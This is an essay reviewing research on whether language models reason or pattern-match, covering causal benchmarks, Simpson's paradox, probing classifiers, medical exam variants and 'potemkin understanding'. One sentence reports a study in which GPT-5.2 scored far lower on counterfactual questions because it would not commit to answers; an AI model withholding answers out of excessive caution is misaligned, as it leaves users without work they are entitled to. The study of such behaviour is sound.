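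(0.29 − 0.30) ÷ (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.01 ÷ 0.41 ≈ −0.024

The drug lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 points, so the answer is "no". But a model could answer "no" without any arithmetic, because drugs don't usually cause freckles.

Replacing the familiar words with placeholders should rule out that shortcut. Among patients not assigned X₁, 18% take it and 30% have X₂. Among patients assigned X₁, 59% take it and 29% have X₂. Does taking X₁ increase the chance of X₂? The calculation is the same and the answer is still "no", but the names X₁ and X₂ don't hint at that answer.

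Qwen2.5-14B, one of the smaller models, answered "no" to the original with 99.5% confidence and "yes" to the altered version with 52.7%. However, the altered version printed in *Caliper* differs from the clean one above. The program replaced "drug" with X₁, "treatment" with X₂ and "freckles" with X₃, and the final question asks whether taking X₁ increases the chance of X₂, so it asks about the treatment instead of the freckles. Patients assigned the treatment take the drug far more often, so "yes" is a defensible answer.

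Another printed item has a different fault. An alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of people who don't, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink" or "coffee", so the altered question begins "Will X₂ coffee increase". Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct "yes" to the original question with certainty. It probably used the numbers, since it isn't common knowledge that coffee sets off alarms, and the broken sentence may have interfered with its answer to the altered question.

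Yu and Zhou printed the examples where confidence fell most, so these are probably worse than average. They acknowledge the bad grammar but argue that it can't explain why the losses were concentrated in familiar topics, which is a reasonable reply for CLadder.

It doesn't help with CRASS and e-CARE, where the answer often depends on the nouns. Suppose a CRASS-style question says that a man dropped a glass on a stone floor and asks what would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow. Once placeholders replace "glass", "floor" and "pillow", nobody can work out the answer. Yu and Zhou didn't test people, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point drop on CRASS a careful human reader would also show.

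According to *Compared to What?* (2026), a tester can change a fact in a prompt only by changing its words, so any effect on the answer mixes the effect of the fact with the effect of the wording. One remedy is to swap one familiar word for another, which keeps the sentence intact so that bad grammar can't explain a change in the answer. In one small demonstration, *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used data on a drink and its drinkers' health. The drink was called either HealthPlus or UltraSugar, and the data showed either benefit or harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so its answers didn't depend on the data either, though half of them were correct.

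### Stories told backwards

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the familiar words but put them into stories where the usual associations fail. They had a model write a short story around a chain of events, each causing the next, then asked whether one event in the story caused another. The stories were clear enough that three graduate students who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from over 98% of a sample of 150 stories.

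Some stories present effects before their causes. In one, a charity fundraiser succeeded because of a wine tasting, which came about because of an art exhibition. GPT-4o did very well when the story presented causes first and much worse when it presented effects first. It seems to have relied on the heuristic that the event mentioned first is the cause.

Other stories contradict common knowledge. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. Asked whether the job led to happiness, a model that goes by the story should say yes. The researchers also built narratives from CauseNet, a database of causal claims found in web text, and separated the cause-and-effect pairs that the model considered atypical from the rest. These are the accuracies on narratives made of real sentences:

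| Method | Story agrees with world knowledge | Story conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Direct question, with step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Model lists all the causal links, and a program reads off the answer | 97.9% | 93.2% |

Asking for all the links in the story nearly closed the gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this makes the model attend to the whole story, while a question about one pair of events lets it rely on what it learned in training. In related experiments, they gave GPT-4o the story and the model's own list of links, then asked the question again. The model didn't use the correct information it had extracted, and the benefit disappeared.

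Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. When the program reads off the answer, it assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A model asked directly has to make that step itself, and it may answer that erosion of a stream's banks doesn't "cause" higher prices several links later. The high scores on ordinary stories can't rule this out, because a model can answer those questions correctly from world knowledge without chaining the links.

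### A treatment that helps overall and harms every group

Numbers can mislead as well as words. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the whole of a dataset reverses within every group. Du and colleagues describe a treatment that seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. These invented figures show how that can happen:

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
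|---|---|---|
| Young | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Old | 3 of 10 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All | 75 of 100 (75%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The treated patients did better overall because most of them were young, and young patients recover more often anyway. To find out what the treatment does, one has to average over the same mix of ages in both cases:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, age) × P(age)

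Half of the 200 patients are young. Treating everyone would give 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% recovery, and treating nobody would give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. Treatment is associated with a recovery rate 30 percentage points higher, but treating everyone instead of nobody would lower the rate by 10 points.

"Compare within groups" is a rule that a model could store without the reason for it. The rule works here because age affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Suppose instead that the groups were patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and that the drug works by lowering blood pressure. Comparing within those groups would hide the benefit. Du and colleagues found models misapplying the idea when asked about real data on research grants in the Netherlands. Every model they tested either blamed gender bias or brought in Simpson's paradox, though the statistics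 supported neither.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, used the paradox to study which evidence a model follows when its evidence conflicts. He trained small models from scratch on sets of numbers from artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden factor made X and Y move in opposite directions, even though raising X raised Y. A prompt could contain observations, which show the misleading pattern, and records of experiments in which someone had set X to a chosen value. The model predicted Y for several settings of X, and Xun checked whether its predictions rose or fell as X increased.

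A model trained on both experimental and observational records changed its answers depending on the records in the prompt, with its weights fixed. Given four experimental records and one observation, it got the direction right in 31 of 37 worlds and reversed it in one. With four observations, it got the direction right in 17 and reversed it in 11. When Xun replaced the contents of the observations with zeros, correct answers rose from 16 to 25 in the 33 worlds he could compare. The prompts held only numerical records, so the misleading data, not a change in wording, must have caused the reversals.

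Following the observations is a heuristic that worked in training, because the observed pattern indicated the right direction for most pairs of variables. Xun concludes that the ability to use experiments is in the weights and that observations in the prompt disable it.

A further test makes that conclusion less certain. Raising X raised Y in all the training worlds, so a model could get the direction right by always predicting a rise. On 27 problems adapted from CLadder in which the true effect was negative, the model trained on both kinds of record got the direction wrong 25 times. Xun then retrained models on worlds with effects in both directions. A model trained only on experiments learned to infer the direction from them, but one trained on both kinds of record learned almost nothing from the experiments. Removing the observations in the earlier test may therefore have let the model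 fall back on predicting a rise as much as it let the model use the experiments.

### When the answer is wrong but the information is there

In Yamin and colleagues' work, models could list causal links that they did not use when answering. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) looked for a similar mismatch inside the model. It used 80 CLadder questions whose stories contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered these yes-or-no questions correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

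Ding and Zhang then trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's activations at the end of the question. They trained it only on questions that agree with common sense. It was right at least 96.9% of the time on the 80 others, for every model. They call this mismatch between a model's activations and its answers "causal tongue-tie" and conclude that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the information.

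How much the classifier shows is debatable. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the main test the correct direction was partly confounded with the format of the question, so the classifier may have picked up the format. They rely more on a set of controlled questions, where it again recovered the answer perfectly from Qwen2.5-14B. But the model's stated answers to those questions were also perfect, so there was no mismatch between them and the classifier's results. A classifier trained on one phrasing also averaged only 67.2% on other phrasings, which suggests that it was not detecting a general representation of cause and effect.

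The model's behaviour is better evidence. When Ding and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one from effect to cause, it was right 98.8% of the time. It scored 26.3% on plain yes-or-no questions about the same stories. Choosing an arrow may be easier because it requires only the direction of influence, but the model had clearly extracted more from the stories than its yes-or-no answers suggested. Similarly, in *Caliper*, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the placeholder questions right after five solved examples, compared with 55.4% without them, though the four other small models didn't improve in the same way.

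Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, used a stricter design in which the evidence stays the same word for word and only the question changes. For example, similar past trends in sixth-grade maths scores support comparing two groups of schools on sixth-grade maths, but not on ninth-grade maths. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's activations got both questions right in 21 of 49 such pairs, while the model's highest-scoring answers were right for both in only four. The classifier had the advantage of learning from 144 labelled examples, but one trained on the model's answer scores instead got eight pairs right. Some information therefore seems to be present inside the model but missing from its answers, though 21 of 49 is under half, and Kong and Li don't claim that the model uses this information.

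Excessive caution can also hide a model's knowledge. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55 points below the much older GPT-4 Turbo on one set of counterfactual questions, mainly because it would not commit to an answer.

All this weakens the evidence from a failed test. In the invented figures for the burning ethanol, a wrong answer favoured caching over understanding by 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6 to 1. If the answer format makes a model that understands fail half the time, the ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.50, or 1.8 to 1. A tester can guard against this by asking the question in a second format before deciding that the model lacks understanding. But if the model understands and still answers wrongly, its understanding doesn't help someone who acts on the answer.

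### From small open models to the strongest ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small or old by late 2026, and the effect of model size varies by study. In *Caliper*, the drop on CLadder was about as large for models near a trillion parameters as for those under 15 billion, and on the other two benchmarks it was larger. So small open models were a fair guide to large open models that had to answer immediately.

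These results are a poorer guide to models that reason first. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model Yu and Zhou tested, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, all smaller drops than the average for the large models. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, so these figures are rough. Qwen3-Max, the only closed model in the study, had to answer immediately and lost 5.0, 22.8 and 18.4 points.

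Xun's models aren't representative of commercial ones. The main one had 25.7 million parameters and was never trained on ordinary language. When he trained a version with 0.93 billion, observations still caused reversals, in 14 of 44 worlds compared with 3 of 50 for a model given only experiments. But the reversals mostly happened in different worlds, and the predictions responded much less to X. Details that changed this much with one increase in size probably won't carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

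The few results for newer closed models are mixed. Chang gave six leading models 1,360 scenarios designed to make them confuse association with intervention, and GPT-5.2 confused the two in only 3.7%. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked open-ended questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded whether each response supported its causal links and covered the points on a checklist, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers, and a low score may mean a thin explanation rather than a false one.

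Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so they can't repeat Ding and Zhang's internal test on them. They can still repeat the behavioural tests, which need only questions and answers. In one, researchers ask the model for a yes or no and then for a choice between two arrows. In the other, they ask about one pair of events and then for every causal link in the story.

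## Medical exam questions with the expected answer removed

A multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among the options, so a candidate who half remembers it only has to recognize the familiar words. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this help by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a public set based on the US medical licensing exam. A clinician then reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was the right choice in 68 of them.

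In the example they print, the option that disappears is "Reassurance". An invented question of the same kind shows the change:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A healthy two-week-old baby has tiny white bumps on the nose. What is the best next step? | The same |
| A | Antibiotic cream | Antibiotic cream |
| B | Steroid cream | Steroid cream |
| C | Skin biopsy | Skin biopsy |
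| D | Reassurance (correct) | None of the other answers (correct) |

The bumps are milia, harmless cysts that clear up by themselves. A doctor who knows this has no reason to choose A, B or C in either version. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning through the case should do equally well on both, because nothing about the baby has changed.

They told all six models to reason step by step before answering. Only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models.

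| Model | Original correct | Altered correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (95.6%) | 54 of 68 (79.4%) | 11 questions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 18 questions |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 40 of 68 (58.8%) | 23 questions |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85.3%) | 33 of 68 (48.5%) | 25 questions |
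| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (80.9%) | 29 of 68 (42.6%) | 26 questions |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives the middle three drops in a different order (23 for Claude, 25 for Gemini, 18 for GPT-4o), but the table is more trustworthy because its before-and-after counts add up. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* mistakenly reported that DeepSeek got six questions wrong. It got 11 of the altered questions wrong, and six is the drop in its number of correct answers. The published confidence intervals also look slightly off, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74, as if someone had computed them on 74 questions.

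### What a missing answer tests

Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign of pattern matching. But a model that could only recognize familiar answers would have scored close to zero, because the expected answers had been removed. Even Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose "none" on 29 of the 68 questions.

Those successes don't prove reasoning either. A model that has memorized "reassurance" as the answer to this question could choose "none" just because "reassurance" isn't among the options. A memorized answer can therefore lead to a pass or a fail, depending on what the model does when that answer is missing.

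A failure is just as hard to interpret. The model may depend on seeing the familiar answer, or it may reject all the other options and still be reluctant to choose "none". The title of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests a related habit, which works well in ordinary exams because "none" is seldom an option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found it among the options in only 352 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a large general-knowledge exam for models.

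People may share this reluctance. Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors or students, but Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and others in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop is bigger than o3-mini's and not much smaller than Claude's. The comparison is loose because the students answered different questions, but it shows that people's scores can also drop by about 20 points.

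Further controls could separate the two readings:

| Change to the question | If the model relies on the answer's familiar wording | If the model avoids "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct option with "none" | Score falls | Score falls |
| Replace a wrong option with "none" | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the correct option but reword it | Score falls | Little change |

Only the last row distinguishes them. For the baby with milia, a tester could replace "Reassurance" with "Tell the parents that no treatment is needed". Bedi and colleagues made only the first change.

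Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions where "none" could sensibly replace an option. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the standard questions, 67.4% when "none" replaced a wrong option and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. So the phrase alone lowers accuracy only a little. Models lost least in mathematics, where a solver can compute the answer before looking at the options.

Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions with "none" among the options. Its accuracy when "none" was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on standard questions barely moved, so the training hadn't taught it much about the subjects, and a good part of the original drop in accuracy must have come from how it handled the format. But its accuracy when "none" was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, which suggests that it had partly learned to choose "none" more often.

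### Questions the models had already answered

In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions with the correct option removed, which they call null-answer questions. They made these from questions that the models had already answered correctly, using 100 for the five larger models. In one version, "None of the above" was one of the options. In another, it appeared only in the instructions, as the reply to give if no option was right. All eight models often failed the first version, and most chose "none" less than 40% of the time on the second.

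Wen and colleagues also asked the models whether a single proposed answer was true or false. OpenAI's o1 was fairly reliable at marking wrong answers as false. It was apparently better at rejecting wrong answers one at a time than at rejecting a whole list. Comparing the two results for each question would show this more directly. Wen and colleagues expect that people would do well on the altered questions, but they didn't test any people.

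In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the "none" option. They removed the right answer from questions in three medical sets and replaced it with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". They told the models to choose this phrase if they had ruled out every other option. The hardest set came from the Clinical Challenges in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which describe difficult real cases. On these, with three wrong options beside the phrase, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random guessing would select the phrase 25% of the time.

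The cases and the wrong options were the same under all three wordings, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that pattern matching doesn't fully explain such failures. They suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to give answers that look helpful, though they didn't compare models before and after that training.

Some of the difference may be reasonable. A model that has ruled out all three options knows that none is correct, which "I don't know" expresses poorly. "None of the Above" is the fairest of the three tests. Even on that test, some wrong choices may be defensible, because Guo and colleagues removed the answer from every question they sampled, whereas Bedi and colleagues' clinician had rejected 32 of 100 such questions. If a question asks what to do next and the best option is missing, the second-best may still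 be worth doing.

### Habits that doctors have too

Another way to test a habit is to add a fact that makes the usual advice wrong. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They designed the set, called M-ARC (mARC-QA in the published version), to trigger the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar problem brings to mind a familiar method and keeps the solver from seeing a better one.

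The psychologist Abraham Luchins described the effect in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, the solver can get 100 by filling the large jug, pouring off 21, then pouring off 3 twice. After several puzzles that need this method, the solver has to measure 20 with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), and many people use it without noticing that 23 − 3 would do.

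In M-ARC, the habitual method gives a wrong answer. One question from Kim and colleagues describes a man with an imaginary syndrome that has left him without a brain. He is lethargic, takes two drugs that reduce clotting, and has an abnormal recording of brain activity. In an ordinary patient, these would suggest bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o recommended treatment to restore clotting, and its explanation mentioned a possible bleed inside the skull. The accepted answer is to ask for more of the patient's history. The usual rule doesn't apply here because it depends on the patient having a brain.

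In another question, a man who has always lived on a space station appears to be asleep, with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. GPT-4o chose a drug that raises blood pressure. The accepted answer is to try waking him up.

A third question has a weaker answer key. A four-year-old boy has broken legs, no left arm and a right arm amputated below the elbow, and a nurse has recorded a dangerously low blood pressure from the right arm. OpenAI's o1 chose to measure it again on his forehead, which is impossible. The accepted answer is to start maintenance fluids, a slow drip, on the view that the reading can't be trusted. But a cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which the boy still has on his right side, so the reading could be real. If it is, he may be in shock and a slow drip is too little.

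Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole set. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%, and o1 with 48%. The physicians still missed about a third of the questions, as expected for an effect that psychologists first found in people.

The physicians and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had trouble with different questions, however. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, the physicians averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 got 51%. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73% and DeepSeek-R1 got about 52%, judging by its overall score. The questions that were hard for physicians were apparently no harder for the model than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that on the questions where the model beat the physicians, it had kept to the stated conditions when most of the physicians had not.

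### Giving the same wrong answer every time

Kim and colleagues also measured confidence. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. They then computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a model is 90% confident on every question and right on half of them:

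0.5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.41

A model that was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were generally worse.

Agreement between repeated answers helps distinguish habit from guessing, though it isn't quite the same as confidence. A model that was guessing would give different answers on different runs, so repeating the same wrong answer fits a habit better. However, a model that misread the question the same way each time would also repeat its answer. The researchers didn't measure the physicians' confidence, so it is unclear whether the models were more overconfident than the physicians.

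M-ARC also lacks an ordinary version of each question, so when a model fails, we can't check whether it would have handled the familiar case. Some of the cases are so strange that models may fail because of the strangeness itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect specifically.

### When the evidence changes but the diagnosis doesn't

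*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair has two diseases that are almost equally probable. The second replaces the findings that point to the first disease with findings that point to the second, and keeps everything else the same. These are cause-changing variants, and because the correct answer is always a diagnosis, a tendency to avoid "none" can't affect the result.

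| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Repeated the first diagnosis on the second case, after getting the first right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

When GPT-5 got the first case right, it switched to the correct diagnosis in the second case only 29% of the time. About half the time it kept the old diagnosis, and the rest of the time it named another disease. Models did especially badly with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and early HIV infection, both of which can resemble more common conditions such as anxiety or flu.

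This is stronger evidence than the missing-option tests because the models failed to respond to a change in the patient. It still doesn't prove that the models answered from habit. A model that doesn't know which findings distinguish the two diseases would also repeat its first answer, and the low scores on the first cases suggest that the models often didn't know. Chen and colleagues built a procedure that makes a model look for distinguishing findings and check them before it decides. With this procedure alone, Qwen3-32B got both cases right 19.9% of the time, up from 11.9%. But the procedure also searches medical literature, so the gain could come from better use of the evidence or from new knowledge.

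A language model wrote the altered cases, and a panel of three models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that the cases pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians then reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%. The physicians could see the intended diagnoses, so there is no score for doctors given only the case.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap has not closed, and there is only limited evidence that it has narrowed. The studies use different questions, so the scores of older and newer models are not directly comparable.

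Some results point to progress. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 percentage points, while the others lost between 26 and 38. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" on about half of the difficult cases and the older GPT-4o on about 30%. Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones generally grows with model size. This is partly because a very small model guesses on both tasks, so its two scores are close, and the gap can grow only once the model starts answering ordinary questions well. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relation between a model's size and its resistance to their altered cases.

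The most recent results come from *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested models released up to July 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA, above the 87% recorded for human experts. The researchers then removed all the options from questions in three exam sets and had the models write their own answers, which another model graded. Average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, but the published figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 66%.

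Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap between 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. A model that answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would score 50.9 + 49.1 ÷ 4, or about 63%. The options must also help in other ways, by cueing the right answer or making it possible to rule out wrong ones. They would help a person too, but no people took the version without options for comparison. Some questions also have several reasonable answers until the options narrow them down.

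To see how much of the exam score came from memorized questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. This test resembles the completion test for riddles, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. For a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions, that advantage adds only about two points to its overall score. The test will have missed some memorized questions, but most correct answers were to questions the model couldn't reconstruct. Memory of particular questions is therefore unlikely to explain most of a high exam score.

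Models also seem to be better at settling on a diagnosis than at listing the possibilities at the start. Technology Networks describes a test of 21 models in which all reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing diseases to investigate.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) designed their MedEvalArena benchmark so that testers can generate new questions for each round, which should keep it useful for longer than a fixed set of questions.

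## Concepts a model can define but not use

An exam covers only a small part of its subject, but it still tests people well because they tend to misunderstand a subject in a few predictable ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same exam may be a poor test of a language model.

Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of the haiku, a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define the haiku wrongly and get every example wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. Because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, a small set of questions can rule out all of these mistakes. The researchers call this set a keystone, and only a person who understands the concept can answer all of it correctly.

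If a model misunderstands haikus in a way that no person does, it could pass the keystone and still lack the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

### The definition in symbols

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where 1 means a string is valid under that interpretation and 0 means it is not. The correct interpretation is f\*. Fₕ contains every interpretation that people have, including mistaken ones, and Fₗ contains every interpretation that a model could have.

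- *Keystone:* a minimal set S ⊆ X such that, for any f in Fₕ, if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.
- *Potemkin understanding:* a model's f matches f\* on every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.
- *Potemkin:* any x that such a model gets wrong, so that f(x) ≠ f\*(x).

A keystone is a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. It is also a valid test of models if the ways models can misunderstand the concept (Fₗ) are the same as the ways people can (Fₕ). It would be enough for every misunderstanding in Fₗ to also be in Fₕ, since the questions would then expose a model's misunderstanding as they do a person's.

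An invented table shows how this works for the haiku:

| Interpretation | "5-7-5" as a definition | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A person who thinks any three short lines will do | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A model that has stored the definition but ignores syllables | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone who can correctly define a haiku also understands what one is, then asking for the definition is enough to test a person's understanding. A set of questions that is sufficient in this way is called a keystone. A model that gives the correct definition but then writes a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables has passed the keystone without understanding the concept. The faulty poem is called a potemkin.

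The argument is valid, but it depends on which interpretations people have. A pupil who has memorized "5-7-5" without learning to count syllables would answer as the model does. If there are such pupils, the definition isn't a keystone even for people. The 5-8-5 poem would be a better keystone, because it reveals the misunderstandings of the pupil and the model as well as those of the other two people.

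### A missing rhyme

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". The third line described a cat sitting, and "about" would have worked. GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

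Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers. That is probably true of an adult with time to check, but the three questions differ in what they require. The definition is in many textbooks, and the last question only requires comparing two words. Filling the gap requires finding a word that fits both the meaning and the rhyme. "Soft" suits a cat and has a vowel close to those in "frost" and "lost", so the nearby lines may have influenced the choice.

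A tester could separate these possibilities by asking GPT-4o which line the gap has to rhyme with. If it names the first line but still fills the gap with "soft", it has applied the definition correctly and failed to find a word that rhymes.

### Thirty-two concepts

The main experiment tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. These were 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined every concept and then had to use it in three ways.

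- *Classification:* say whether an example fits the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.
- *Generation:* write an example that meets extra conditions, such as a paradox about friendship that contains a given word.
- *Editing:* change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it.

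The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, their failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The first figure needs converting. Since guessing gives the wrong answer to half of all yes-or-no questions, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would mean chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. (The proceedings version prints an average of 0.44, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

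A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the results, and it halves all three rates. Only the classification rate should be halved. In game theory, each model generated one example for each of the nine concepts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a failure rate of 1.00. Halving that rate would mean four and a half errors in nine examples, which is impossible.

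Averaging the seven models' error rates within each field, with classification halved, gives a more varied picture:

| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were good at writing examples of psychological biases but poor at spotting them in Reddit posts. In game theory, they were better at recognizing examples than at writing them. This suggests that the models didn't simply lack some of the concepts, because then a field with many errors on one task should have many on the others.

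The tasks probably explain much of this. One game theory task was to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it had an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A student who understands the idea could easily make a mistake. The labels on the Reddit posts came from a majority vote of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong on a post the psychologists had disagreed about. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate is a poor measure of the other two fields.

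### Missing concepts or failed execution

Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard, and they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. It then failed to name a length that would make a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would work.

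The triangle is a convincing example, but the researchers picked it to make their point, and they didn't give the tasks to people. The forum post makes the same objection and adds that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

Another explanation is that the models have the concepts but make mistakes when applying them. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models often state a correct principle and then fail to carry out the computation it requires. *CORE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. When a model failed an exercise, the researchers asked it to describe the concept involved, and most of the descriptions were accurate.

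*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the wording, and a model may fail because of how the system splits words into tokens. Tokens could plausibly explain trouble with haikus and rhymes, since a model receives pieces of written words and no sounds, but they can't explain the triangle example.

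Models can also fail to use text they have memorized, even when the task needs almost no skill. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 500 invented facts, such as one about a film director called Paxton presenting an idea to a producer called Helen. The models completed the sentences word for word 76% to 87% of the time. When asked to complete a sentence naming the director or the producer, they were right only 10% to 24% of the time. Training on some questions of this kind raised the scores on the rest to between 16% and 31%, so the unfamiliar format caused only part of the failure. Larger models tended to do better, and the largest tested had 14 billion parameters.

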